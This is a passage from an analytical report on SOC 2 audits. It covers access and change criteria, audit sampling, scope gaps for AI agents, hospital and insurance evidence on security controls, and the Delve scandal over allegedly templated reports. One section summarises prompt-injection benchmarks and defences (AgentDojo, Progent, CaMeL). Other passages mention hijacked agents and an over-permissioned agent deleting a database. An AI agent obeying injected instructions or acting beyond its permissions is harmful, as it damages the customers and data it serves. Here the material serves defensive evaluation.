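Some auditors treat the points of focus as more binding than the AICPA does. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, calls the revisions "new control requirements". The firm reports that most of its clients needed only minor changes because they already had the necessary controls.

The 2017 criteria, with the 2022 points of focus, still applied in August 2026, according to the audit firm Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026). In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG says it expects forthcoming criteria to cover AI.

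### The criteria for access, changes and suppliers

Five of the common criteria matter most for deciding which people and software can act in a supplier's systems. The table lists typical controls for meeting them, but a supplier may choose others.

| Criterion | What the supplier must do | Typical control |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Protect its systems and data with access-control technology | Staff log in through one central service with a password and a second factor |
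| CC6.2 | Register and authorise users before giving them credentials, and remove the credentials when the authorisation ends | A manager approves each new account in a ticket, and IT disables leavers' accounts within 24 hours |
| CC6.3 | Base permissions on roles, responsibilities and system design, considering least privilege and segregation of duties | Each job comes with a fixed set of permissions, which managers review every quarter |
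| CC8.1 | Authorise, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures | The release system blocks any code change that a second developer has not approved |
| CC9.2 | Assess and manage the risks from vendors and business partners | The security team reads the SOC 2 reports of important vendors once a year |

CC6.1 applies to software as well as to people. Under its points of focus, the supplier registers and authorises new software before giving it credentials, and removes the credentials when the software is no longer in use. These steps fit an AI agent's service account quite well, although the text was written before companies used such agents.

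CC6.3 requires only that a supplier give "consideration" to least privilege, so an agent may have broad permissions if the supplier can explain why it needs them. The quarterly review comes from a point of focus that recommends reviewing access periodically, not from the criterion itself.

CC8.1 covers more than code. An agent's behaviour also depends on its supplier's standing instructions and the underlying language model, and adding a sentence to those instructions can change what the agent does as much as a new software release. Wolf & Company advises that nobody should approve or test their own change. A supplier may apply that rule strictly to code while a product manager edits the agent's instructions on a settings page without review.

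If the supplier rents its model from another company, a model update can reach the supplier's customers without the supplier changing anything. CC9.2 then matters more than CC8.1. Reading the model company's SOC 2 report once a year is a weak control, because the report may show that the model company tested its update, but the supplier still needs to check how its own agent behaves afterwards.

### One leaver control in a Type 2 test

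Suppose a supplier of expense-report software has a control that requires IT to disable every departing employee's account within 24 hours. If the supplier orders a Type 2 report for the calendar year, the auditor has to test how the control operated throughout that year.

The auditor first needs the population, meaning every case in which the control should have operated. The personnel system lists 140 people who left during the year. The auditor compares this list with payroll records, because anyone missing from it could not be sampled.

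The auditor then picks 25 of the 140 at random and compares each person's last day with the time the directory disabled their account. IT met the deadline for 23. One account stayed open for three days and another for 41 days. The auditor records both as exceptions, meaning the control did not operate as the supplier described.

The next step is to find out how much the exceptions matter. The login records show that nobody used either account after its owner left, and the quarterly access review eventually caught the second one. Management explains in a written response that a department reported both departures late, and that the personnel system now closes accounts automatically. Such responses usually appear in a part of the report that the auditor's opinion does not cover, so until the next examination customers can rely only on the supplier's claim that the fix works.

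Two exceptions would probably not stop the auditor from concluding that the supplier met CC6.2 if another control covered the same risk. The opinion would then be unqualified, or "clean", and a customer would learn about the 41 days only by reading the detailed test results. If IT had missed the deadline for nine of the 25 and the quarterly reviews had not caught the open accounts, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion by stating that the controls were effective except in this respect. A Type 1 report would not include any of these findings, because it covers only whether the control was suitably designed on one date.

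The sample is a reasonable way to learn whether IT usually disables accounts on time, but it is likely to miss a single forgotten login, which is all an intruder needs. If one of the 140 accounts stayed open all year, a random sample of 25 would miss it 82% of the time (115 divided by 140). If four stayed open, the sample would miss all four about 45% of the time. Sampling is hard to defend for this control because a short script could compare all the leavers with all the open accounts.

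The test also covers only people, so the service account of an AI agent that the supplier retired in March would not be among the 140. To test whether that account was removed, the auditor would need to compare a complete list of service accounts and tokens with a list of the software still in use. The supplier may not have either list.

### What a clean report can leave out

The supplier's management decides which services, categories and period the SOC 2 report covers, and whether it is Type 1 or Type 2. A customer therefore has to compare the report's scope with what it is buying.

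Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplies AI models, through a service named Bedrock, as well as ordinary computing. In one SOC audit of AWS, the accounting firm Ernst & Young evaluated 92 controls over processes that included encrypted data transfers and software development, according to Schoenfeld. A customer can infer little from that number about whether the report covers a particular AI service, and has to check the system boundary, which determines the products, infrastructure and staff that the auditor examined. AWS's published list of the services within its SOC reports includes Bedrock. At a smaller supplier, the boundary may include the main product but not a recently added AI assistant.

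The usefulness of a SOC 2 report also depends on which categories it covers. AWS says its report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It does not cover processing integrity, the category for whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. The report can therefore help a customer judge how well AWS protects the text the customer sends to a model, but it provides no assurance that the model's answer is correct or that an agent will act on it sensibly.

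A company that builds an agent on Bedrock usually names AWS as a subcontractor in its SOC 2 report and excludes AWS's controls, which accountants call the carve-out method. The agent's customers then need AWS's report as well, and a third report if the agent also sends data to a separate search company. Under the alternative, the inclusive method, the auditor examines the subcontractor's controls too. This requires the subcontractor's cooperation, and a large cloud provider has little reason to cooperate for every small client.

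Other controls belong to the customer. Under AWS's "shared responsibility model", AWS protects the underlying computers, while customers set the permissions of their own accounts. If a customer gives its agent an administrator's role and the agent deletes a database, every control in AWS's report may still have worked. A SOC 2 report normally lists the controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate. For an agent that reads company email, the list might include choosing which mailboxes it can open and revoking its OAuth tokens when the customer stops using it. A customer that doesn't read this list may fail to operate the most important access controls.

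The period a report covers can also be short. According to the Journal of Accountancy, there was no generally accepted minimum when the AICPA launched SOC 2, but the period had to be long enough for the auditor to form an opinion. A report for January to March contains no evidence about an agent that the supplier launched in May. Suppliers often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement by management that nothing important has changed since the period ended.

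### AI products under the 2017 criteria

Auditors currently assess AI products under the existing SOC 2 criteria. The accounting firm Baker Tilly notes that AI-specific rules and frameworks, such as the EU AI Act and ISO 42001, are not formally part of SOC 2. It suggests that suppliers can address the general criteria by restricting who may read training data or alter a model (CC6), and by recording every model version and testing each one for accuracy and bias before release (CC8.1). Outside datasets and APIs fall under CC9.2.

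If the supplier includes the processing integrity category, Baker Tilly also recommends checking the data that goes into a model, logging errors in its output and watching for drift, a gradual decline in the model's performance. These controls are among the most useful for a customer that wants to know whether an agent does its job, but they are also among the easiest to avoid because the supplier can leave the category out.

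Much of this advice suits companies that train their own models. A supplier that rents a model and connects it to customers' email and accounting systems has different risks. Its customers need to know which tools the agent can use, whether it acts with its own permissions or those of the employee who asked, and whether it can approve something it started. An auditor can examine all of this under CC6.3 if the supplier has written controls for it or the auditor insists that the existing ones are not enough.

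Baker Tilly also describes a 2022 point of focus under which suppliers assess the security effects of a new architecture before using it. Adding an agent to an existing product is a good occasion for this assessment. But neither the criteria nor the points of focus mention prompt injection, a term that came into common use only a few weeks before the AICPA published the revision in October 2022. An auditor can still ask about prompt injection when considering the supplier's risk assessment, but whether they do depends on how well they understand agents.

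Suppliers also use AI internally, for example to write code or operate controls. According to KPMG, auditors have to determine when such uses are relevant to an examination. If an agent disables accounts when employees leave the supplier, it is part of the control being tested, even if the supplier's product contains no AI.

Suppliers write their own controls, so two of them can hold clean reports after very different tests. For example, two companies might sell similar invoice agents. At one, the auditor logs in as a junior clerk, asks the agent to show the executives' salaries and confirms that the system blocks the request. At the other, the auditor confirms that management approved an AI policy and that employees completed a training course. If both controls operate without exceptions, both companies may receive unqualified opinions on security, even though only the first test produced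 evidence about what the agent can do.

### Flexible criteria, for and against

Flexible criteria can suit both a payroll company with twelve employees and a global cloud provider, whereas a detailed rule that makes sense for one could be useless or too expensive for the other. Detailed rules can also become outdated. Many security policies required employees to change their passwords every few months until the US standards agency NIST advised against the practice in 2017, because people responded by choosing weaker passwords. Because SOC 2's criteria are flexible, auditors could examine AI products as soon as suppliers began to sell them, without waiting for an agreed definition of an agent.

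PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is more prescriptive than SOC 2. It requires companies to revoke a leaver's access immediately and to remove or disable inactive accounts within 90 days. Any two companies that pass a PCI DSS assessment have therefore at least met the same deadlines, which is not true of SOC 2. Built In notes that sceptics consider a SOC 2 report useless at face value for this reason, because a customer has to study its details to learn anything. Large companies often send their suppliers a security questionnaire as well, so the report has not fully replaced the repeated inquiries that SAS 70 was meant to reduce.

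The contents of SOC 2 reports vary widely. The accounting firm CBIZ reviewed 193 SOC reports for its 2024 benchmark study, up from 154 the year before. Among the SOC 2 reports, the share with more than 150 security controls rose from 16% to 23%. A higher count does not necessarily mean better security, because one supplier may describe as five controls what another describes as one. AWS has 92 controls, fewer than many smaller companies.

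The skeptics' objection is strongest for buyers who check only that a report exists. An experienced security team can learn a lot from the description of the tests, provided the tests took place. That is in doubt for the reports that the start-up Delve allegedly mass-produced. It would help the many buyers without such a team if every report gave a few facts in the same form, such as the longest time an account stayed open after its user left the company and whether the auditor tested the permissions of AI agents. Customers could then compare suppliers' results, and suppliers could still design their own controls.

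### No studies of outcomes

Schoenfeld's study, among the first systematic research on SOC audits, examines who buys them and what they cost. Companies with a SOC audit paid about $900,000 more a year in audit-related fees, an increase of roughly 70%. That would pay for 3,000 hours of work at an assumed rate of $300 an hour. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $6.2 million on SOC audits in 2018. The sample consists of very large companies, so a start-up would normally pay far less.

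Schoenfeld argues that if managers choose rationally, companies get at least as much value from the audits as they pay in fees. That is plausible, but the value may come from sales rather than security. A supplier that would lose a $5 million contract without a SOC 2 report has good reason to spend $900,000 on one, even if the audit prevents no break-ins.

No published study appears to have tested whether suppliers with SOC 2 reports suffer fewer or less costly breaches than similar suppliers without them. Such a study would be difficult because the reports are confidential and the SEC does not collect them, so Schoenfeld had to gather the data by hand. Suppliers that seek a report may also differ from the rest, since they tend to have larger customers and hold more valuable data, which could attract more attacks. An insurer that sees both its clients' reports and their claims would be better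 placed to make the comparison.

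## Hospital attestations, insurance claims and data breaches

There are no outcome studies of SOC 2, so the closest evidence comes from US hospitals and the insurance industry. Researchers have studied hospitals, many of which attested to security measures to collect federal money. The insurance industry has compared what companies say about their controls with the insurance claims they later file.

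### Hospitals that attested for money

The HITECH Act of 2009 offered payments to hospitals and doctors who adopted electronic health records and put them to "meaningful use". A 75-bed hospital could receive up to $3.5 million. The rules also required a hospital to conduct or review a security risk analysis, install the necessary updates and correct the deficiencies it had identified (Fierce Healthcare, 2010).

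Each hospital attested to this itself. SOAPware's *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a page from a vendor of medical records software, reproduces the version for individual practitioners, who only had to "attest YES". An accountant would call that an assertion, and it resembles management's own report under Section 404(a) without an accompanying auditor's report.

A false attestation could still be expensive. In *Kansas hospital pays $250K to settle charges*, the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2019) relayed a report that Coffey Health System, which runs a 25-bed hospital, agreed to pay $250,000 over allegations that it falsely attested to the risk analysis. The payment programme has since changed its name and form, but it still requires the risk analysis attestation every year, according to the compliance guide *HITECH Meaningful Use and Promoting Interoperability*.

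### Breaches after attestation

Hospitals that attested probably had larger IT departments to begin with, so simply comparing them with hospitals that did not attest would be misleading. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) instead matched attesting hospitals with similar ones that had not attested, using a propensity score (the estimated probability that a hospital with given characteristics would attest), and compared how breaches changed in the two groups. For example, if breaches fell from six to three per 100 attesting hospitals and from five to four per 100 of the others, the estimated effect would be two fewer breaches per 100 hospitals, because one of the three breaches eliminated in the attesting group would probably have disappeared anyway.

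The results depended on the kind of breach. Hospitals that attested to the programme's first stage had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not improve further in the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

The early fall in outside breaches makes sense if the deadline prompted hospitals to install overdue updates, which is largely a one-off job. The early rise in accidents is harder to interpret. Hospitals had to use electronic records to qualify, and staff make more mistakes with unfamiliar software, so the records system may have caused the accidents. Hospitals that have just analysed their risks may also notice more accidents. Matching cannot separate these explanations or account for unrecorded differences between hospitals, such as a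 new security chief who both pushes for the attestation and fixes the firewall.

The finding on malicious insiders is the most relevant to access control. An employee who looks up a neighbour's medical history usually has a valid login, and a risk analysis or software update does not necessarily limit which records the employee can open. A hijacked AI agent also works through a valid login.

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, was less encouraging about compliance. It jointly estimated the effect of breaches on compliance and the effect of compliance on breaches. In hospitals with mature security operations, breaches hurt compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security, possibly because these hospitals already did most of what the rules require. The study also measured perceived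 compliance, which could differ from what a strict inspector would have found.

### Symbolic adoption

A hospital can buy a security product mainly to satisfy a regulator and then hardly use it. Organisational researchers call this symbolic adoption, as opposed to substantive adoption, in which the practice becomes part of everyday work. Angst, Block and colleagues compare symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm sticker and no alarm in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017).

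The study covered nearly 4,000 US hospitals in 2005, rising to 5,882 in 2013, and identified 938 breaches. It measured security investment by counting up to ten technologies per hospital, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers. Each technology counted equally, and the data did not show whether the whole hospital used it or only one department.

Angst and colleagues could not tell directly from their data whether a hospital's adoption was symbolic either, so they used a growth mixture model, which looks for hidden groups whose outcomes develop differently over time. The model used each hospital's breach history to estimate its probability of belonging to each of two groups. Older, smaller, for-profit and faith-based hospitals were more likely to be in the group the researchers called symbolic. Teaching hospitals were less likely to be in it, although the researchers had expected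 the opposite.

Before the split into groups, each additional security technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach at the start of the period (converted from the model's logarithmic scale). In the symbolic group, the odds associated with each technology then rose by about 6% per year. The substantive group showed no significant trend, so its hospitals avoided this deterioration but did not become safer as they invested.

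By 2013, the model's estimated chance of a breach was 37.8 percentage points higher for a symbolic adopter than for a substantive one with the same average investment. That gap is very large, given that only about 2% of all hospitals had a recorded breach that year. If the model fits the overall rate, symbolic adopters can make up little more than 5% of hospitals. The finding may therefore concern a few hospitals with very bad records rather than a common style of management.

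Comparing breaches between the groups is also partly circular, because the model used breach histories to form them. The hospital characteristics offer some independent support, but a small, old hospital could suffer breaches because it is short of money, even if its staff take security seriously. The breach count is uncertain too. The researchers counted every hospital in a health system that had a breach, which gave 515 affected hospitals for 2005 to 2010. A 2014 article by Kwon and Johnson, which drew on the same databases, counted 234.

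Hospitals with more security technology might have more breaches because they buy it after being attacked. Angst and colleagues tested this by varying the order of purchases and breaches in their analysis, and their results barely changed. They suspect that publicity about new security systems attracts hackers. Better equipment may also detect breaches that other hospitals miss, which is plausible because they cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is discovered. Whatever the reason, the number of security products a hospital owned did not reliably indicate how safe it was, and a checklist often records little more than that number.

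### Questionnaires compared with claims

Companies that want cyber insurance answer long questionnaires about their controls. Marsh, a large insurance broker, has compared thousands of these answers with later claims. The most useful account of its method is *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, published in 2023.

The analysts reduced each answer to yes or no and matched the answers to US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They included incidents that a company reported but that led to no insured loss. For each control they calculated a "signal strength":

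*probability of an incident without the control ÷ probability of an incident with it*

If 22 of every 1,000 companies without a control had an incident, and 10 of every 1,000 with it did, the signal strength would be 2.2. A figure below 1 means companies with the control had incidents more often. The table gives seven of the ten strongest results, with the share of companies that reported each control.

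| Control the company reported | Signal strength | Companies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces and restores approved system settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Security monitoring with set alert thresholds | 2.19 | 88% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
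| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The control in the second row is the closest to least privilege. Companies that managed administrator rights centrally had about a third as many incidents as those that did not, but only 35% reported doing so. None of the ten strongest questions was about access reviews or an outside audit.

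Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, did surprisingly badly. Requiring it for remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25. The figure was 0.85 for administrators' accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data and systems, so companies that said they required MFA in either of these two cases had slightly more incidents than those that said they didn't. Companies that required it in all three situations did better, with a combined figure of 1.44. Partial coverage may achieve little because an attacker who meets MFA on one route can look for another.

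The ratios are hard to read as the effect of each control. Marsh McLennan considered every control in isolation, although companies with one good control tend to have others, and it warned against adding or multiplying the figures. The patching results show the problem, because it would be odd if fixing high-severity flaws quickly prevented more incidents than fixing critical ones, which are more dangerous. A company that can fix the less urgent flaws within a week is probably well run in other ways, which must account for some of its advantage. The hardening figure is also uncertain because only 4% of companies lacked the control, so a few more or fewer incidents in that group could change the ratio a lot.

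A 2025 update looked more closely at how companies used their controls. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of companies with endpoint detection and response, a basic control in which software watches computers for signs of an attack, had grown from 82% to 91% in two years. According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), each 25% increase in the share of computers covered went with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that companies did better still if they let the software block attacks instead of only raising alerts.

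Other differences were smaller. Companies that used phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than those with ordinary MFA. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, even though a rehearsal does not close any route into a system. Marsh suggests that rehearsals lead companies to improve their other controls, but careful companies may also be more likely to rehearse. Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks* quotes the analysts as writing that "the quality of implementation may be as important as the presence of controls".

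Evidence from outside Marsh partly supports its findings. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of academic and industry studies, found that the two most effective measures were consistently attack surface management (finding and reducing the systems an outsider can reach) and frequent patching, both of which limit what an attacker can do.

### When companies grade themselves

A company that wants insurance has a reason to answer yes when asked whether it has a control. Marsh McLennan notes that companies without certain controls risked being refused cover. False answers usually make a control look weaker than it is. Suppose 3% of companies without a control have an incident each year, compared with 1% of companies with it, a true ratio of 3. If a fifth of the companies that answer yes don't have the control, the incident rate among all those answering yes rises to 1.4%,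 and the ratio falls to about 2.1.

The patching questions were also weak because they asked about a company's *target*, so a company could truthfully answer yes and still miss the target every month. An auditor who inspected the patch records would find the missed targets, which is an advantage of an audit over a questionnaire.

Insurers do not always check a company's controls closely. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) draws on interviews with underwriters, who decide whether to insure a company and at what price, and others in the industry. Participants generally said they collected very little information, if any, at renewal. At some renewals, they asked only whether the client's business had changed or whether the client had made a claim in the past 12 months. The answers an insurer has on file may therefore describe controls that the company has since changed or switched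 off.

Selection also affects the results. Companies with very poor security may never get insurance, so the claims leave out the cases in which a basic control might matter most. Large companies are more likely to use MFA and also attract more attackers, which could explain the figures below 1, because the ratio does not adjust for size. Insurance might also attract attackers who expect a payout. Marsh's *MythBusters*, a study with the University of St. Gallen, concludes that buying insurance does not change a company's risk of an attack, although Marsh earns money by arranging it.

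### Testing limits on agents

The Marsh McLennan claims date from before companies used AI agents widely, so they give only indirect guidance on agents. MFA does not suit agents well, because an agent that runs overnight cannot answer a prompt on a phone. The two strongest controls have closer equivalents for agents. A company can keep an agent's tools and standing instructions in an approved configuration and automatically restore it after any unauthorised change, and it can withhold administrator rights from the agent's account.

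Researchers can also run better experiments on agents than on hospitals. They cannot easily assign hospitals to adopt a control, but they can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a limit on its permissions. Any difference in the results then comes from the limit, because the runs are otherwise identical.

AgentDojo, a test that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, contains 97 tasks in settings such as email and banking and 629 security cases that use prompt injection. In one defence, the agent chooses the tools it needs for a task before it reads any outside material, and the rest are removed. An agent asked to summarise a document would lose the ability to send email. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this defence cut the share of hijacking attempts that succeeded from around half to 7.5%, and the agent completed no fewer tasks when there was no attack.

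The defence cannot help when the attacker needs only the tools that the task requires, which was true of 17% of the security cases. An agent that pays bills has to keep its payment tool, but the company can limit how the agent uses it, for example by allowing payments only to approved suppliers. *Progent* (2025), by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, tested rules of this kind. A separate program checks each action against the rules before the action takes effect, so a hostile instruction cannot make the agent skip the check. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 41.2% to 2.2%, and the agent remained about as useful.

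Stricter separation reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone and another, which has no tools, reads the outside material. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether the agent may send it to a given destination. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. A company might accept that loss for an agent with access to its bank account but not for one that books meeting rooms.

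These percentages do not forecast losses, and they cannot be used to rank the defences because the three tests used different models and attacks. Newer models may resist more attacks without these defences, and an attacker can study a company's rules to look for a harmful action they allow. Even so, the tests provide stronger evidence about cause and effect than anything in the hospital or insurance data, and an auditor could directly test the limits they examined.

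### The attestation's share of the effect

None of these studies isolates the effect of attestation, which would require comparing organisations that have the same controls and differ only in whether anyone attested to them. Kwon and Johnson's 2018 study measured attestation together with whatever hospitals did to qualify for it, Marsh measured controls whether or not anyone had checked them, and the agent experiments involved no attestation.

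The most direct evidence that an outside examination can help prevent data breaches comes from financial auditing. Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, found that breaches became less likely when audits improved for reasons that probably had nothing to do with the company's own security. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects careful companies choosing better auditors. But financial auditors test controls independently, whereas hospitals in the meaningful use programme only had to answer yes, so the result provides little evidence about self-attestation.

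An attestation can reduce agent hijackings only if it leads companies to add, correct or keep using limits on their agents. Suppose a limit lowers the attack success rate from 41% to 2%, as in the *Progent* test, and the prospect of an audit raises the share of agents with that limit from 60% to 80%. The success rate across all agents would then fall by about eight percentage points, a fifth of the limit's full effect. If every company already had the limit and would have kept it anyway, the audit would prevent no attacks, although it could still reassure customers. No published study appears to have measured how much audits change the use of such limits.

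## Delve and the alleged mass production of SOC 2 reports

An audit can hardly improve controls that nobody tests. In March 2026, an anonymous client accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of producing SOC 2 reports for hundreds of companies without any real testing. Delve denies the accusation, and no court, regulator or professional body appears to have made a public finding on it.

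Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Compliance software collects evidence from a client's systems, such as lists of user accounts, and presents it to the auditor. This can make an audit cheaper, and also better, because a program can check every case instead of a sample. Delve advertised that its AI would get companies through an audit in days instead of months.

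### The leaked drafts

In late December 2025, several hundred Delve clients received an email saying that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public, and that Delve was writing the reports itself. Kaushik confirmed to clients that human error had exposed the spreadsheet and that it linked to draft reports, but he called the claims about the audits false. In March, *Delve*, a long Substack post by DeepDelver, analyzed the files. DeepDelver worked for one of the clients and had compared notes with people at others.

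The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and DeepDelver found near-identical text throughout. One sentence, about security software that scans employees' devices, appears in 493 of them, but this does not mean that 493 reports match from beginning to end. The leaked spreadsheet also includes duplicates and trial runs, one of them for a company named "g", so fewer than 494 companies were probably involved.

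That sentence comes from the part of the report where a supplier describes its own system. The auditors' test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver found that all 259 Type 2 reports gave the same reasons for not testing four controls. According to the reports, for instance, no client had lost a customer during the period or made a significant change to its key staff. If a start-up has a 95% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that 259 start-ups all do so is about one in 600,000. The explanations for two of the four controls were also missing the same word in every report.

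Some of the drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and the results, even though the clients had not yet described their company, supplied a network diagram or signed anything. An auditor can reasonably use the same list of tests for every client, and most probably do. But the auditor can't know the results, such as how many accounts IT closed late, before examining the client's accounts.

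Auditors can change a draft before signing it, so the final versions matter. DeepDelver compared the drafts and final reports for two clients, Ziina and Cluely, found that only the auditor's signature differed, and said the same was true of the others. This is strong evidence that the auditors did not rewrite the drafts, but weaker evidence that they did no testing, since an auditor who tested everything and found no problems might also leave the wording alone. The four identical explanations make it hard to believe that this happened with all 259 reports.

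The post also describes evidence of events that never took place. Delve's platform offered pre-written minutes of a board meeting, which DeepDelver's employer adopted although its board had not met. Clients could accept three pre-written security incidents as proof that they had rehearsed their response, and ten standard risks as their risk assessment. More seriously, DeepDelver says that Delve marked security training, background checks and laptop checks as complete for employees who had done none of them. If that happened, a badly labelled template cannot explain it.

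According to the post, the affected controls included access controls. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) highlights the allegation that reports rated controls as effective despite missing evidence for access reviews and logging. Delve also hosted public "trust pages" on which clients listed their security measures. DeepDelver examined 322 of them and found the same 51 controls on 321, including "Access reviews conducted" and "Access revoked upon termination". A client could publish the page before doing any work. The platform had a form for recording that someone's access had ended, but the client's own staff filled it in.

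Reports varied among Delve's clients. The software company Lovable used the audit firm Prescient Assurance rather than Accorp, which most of Delve's SOC 2 clients used, and DeepDelver considered Prescient's tests and conclusions specific to Lovable. Duos Edge, part of a listed company, wrote its own detailed and apparently accurate system description, but its auditor's tests were the same as those in other clients' reports and did not cover many of the measures it described. The allegations are therefore strongest for the reports prepared for Accorp.

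### Delve's reply

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that does not conduct audits or issue reports. Delve gives auditors access to the evidence and gives clients a draft report to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently, and only they issue the final report and opinion. Clients may bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network, whose firms also work with other compliance platforms.

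Delve attributes the shared text to templates. Most compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on the AICPA's criteria, so the company expects reports to overlap, and it says the auditors supplied the report templates. It calls the minutes and policies starting points that clients have to review and correct. Delve also rejects the claim that only 14 of its integrations collect data automatically, and says it has more than 120 integrations and connected services.

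Much of Delve's account is reasonable. Two small software companies that rent servers from the same cloud provider may well need the same controls, and a client that signs minutes of a meeting that never happened has made a false statement, no matter who drafted them. Templates are harder to defend for the supposedly independent examiner's findings, which the leaked drafts also contained. If the auditors wrote those findings into the template, as Delve's account implies, they bear much of the blame, but the findings would still have been written before the tests.

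The auditors' working papers could settle the question, because they should show what each auditor inspected and when. Neither Delve nor Accorp appears to have published any.

### Apologies and lawsuits

On 3 April, Delve's founders blamed a "coordinated smear campaign" and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context, The Tech reported. Delve said it had evidence that an attacker had bought its product under false pretences and stolen data. Kaushik had already confirmed that the leaked drafts were Delve's, and the alleged theft would not make them less authentic.

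The next day Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Kaushik said the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news service. Delve removed audit firms it considered substandard from its network, offered clients free re-audits and penetration tests, and promised to label its templates more clearly. These steps amount to an admission that some of the auditors it had recommended were inadequate, but not that Delve wrote their conclusions or that anybody committed fraud. Y Combinator's decision does not establish either claim. Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

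Delve also became a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach. On 27 March attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to language models. The versions were available for about 40 minutes and affected several companies, including Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve. In an amended complaint of 5 April in a Texas federal court, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran sued Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker on behalf of people whose data the attackers took, according to the website ComplianceHub.Wiki.

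The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. That number matches the count of SOC 2 files in the Substack post, so it is probably not independent confirmation. The plaintiffs also face a problem in showing that Delve's conduct caused their harm. A careful auditor might have asked who could publish a new version of LiteLLM and whether one stolen password was enough to do it, but LiteLLM's maker would have written its own controls and could have received a clean report without being asked either question. Mercor itself was not a Delve client. It is also unclear whether a careful audit would have prevented the breach at Context.ai, another reported Delve client, which reached the cloud company Vercel. No court appears to have ruled on the claims against Delve.

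Responsibility for a case like this is split among several bodies. The AICPA can discipline its members, and state boards of accountancy can suspend an audit firm's licence, but neither has that power over a software company. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive customers about security. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of public companies but does not inspect SOC 2 examinations.

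### Why a weak report can pass

The supplier that needs a clean SOC 2 report chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports many exceptions risks losing the client. A platform that recommends auditors can increase the pressure, because an audit firm loses a few thousand dollars if one start-up leaves but could lose hundreds of engagements if the platform stops recommending it. DeepDelver says Delve told clients that none of them had ever failed an audit. A good auditor would find that record odd, though it would reassure most buyers of a SOC 2 report.

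Price competition leaves auditors little time for testing. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's employer $15,000 for SOC 2. When the employer considered a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 certification and a penetration test. DeepDelver later approached the auditors directly and received an offer of less than $2,000 for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 together. At $300 an hour, $2,000 buys less than seven hours of work, but spending 20 minutes on each of 51 controls would take 17 hours. A rate of $50 an hour would buy more time, but the fee also had to cover the ISO audit.

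Suppliers usually want the report to close a sale, which makes speed attractive as well as a low price. DeepDelver's employer spent about four hours on Delve's tasks, plus two hours per employee. Doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours. Oliver, who had not verified the allegations, argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the market had already turned SOC 2 into a checkbox exercise.

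Many buyers do not read the report, which makes this easier. Chio, whose company Coverbase sells an alternative way of checking suppliers, writes that procurement teams relax and move on once they receive it. That matches DeepDelver's experience with quite a few large buyers. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and their requests exposed problems that the clean audit opinion had hidden. DeepDelver's employer could not produce a real version of either document and lost several contracts while it tried to catch up.

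Even a careful reader would struggle to spot copied test results, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and a buyer usually sees one supplier's report at a time. "No customer terminations during the period" is believable in a single report. The repetition became obvious only when someone could search hundreds of reports. A company with 500 suppliers could run the same search on the reports it already holds.

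The person who relies on the report may also be several steps removed from its buyer. ComplianceHub.Wiki points out that buyers do not always bear the risk when a report is wrong. The contractors who sent Mercor their identity documents had no part in choosing LiteLLM's auditor, and most had probably never heard of LiteLLM.

### The AICPA's warning and peer review

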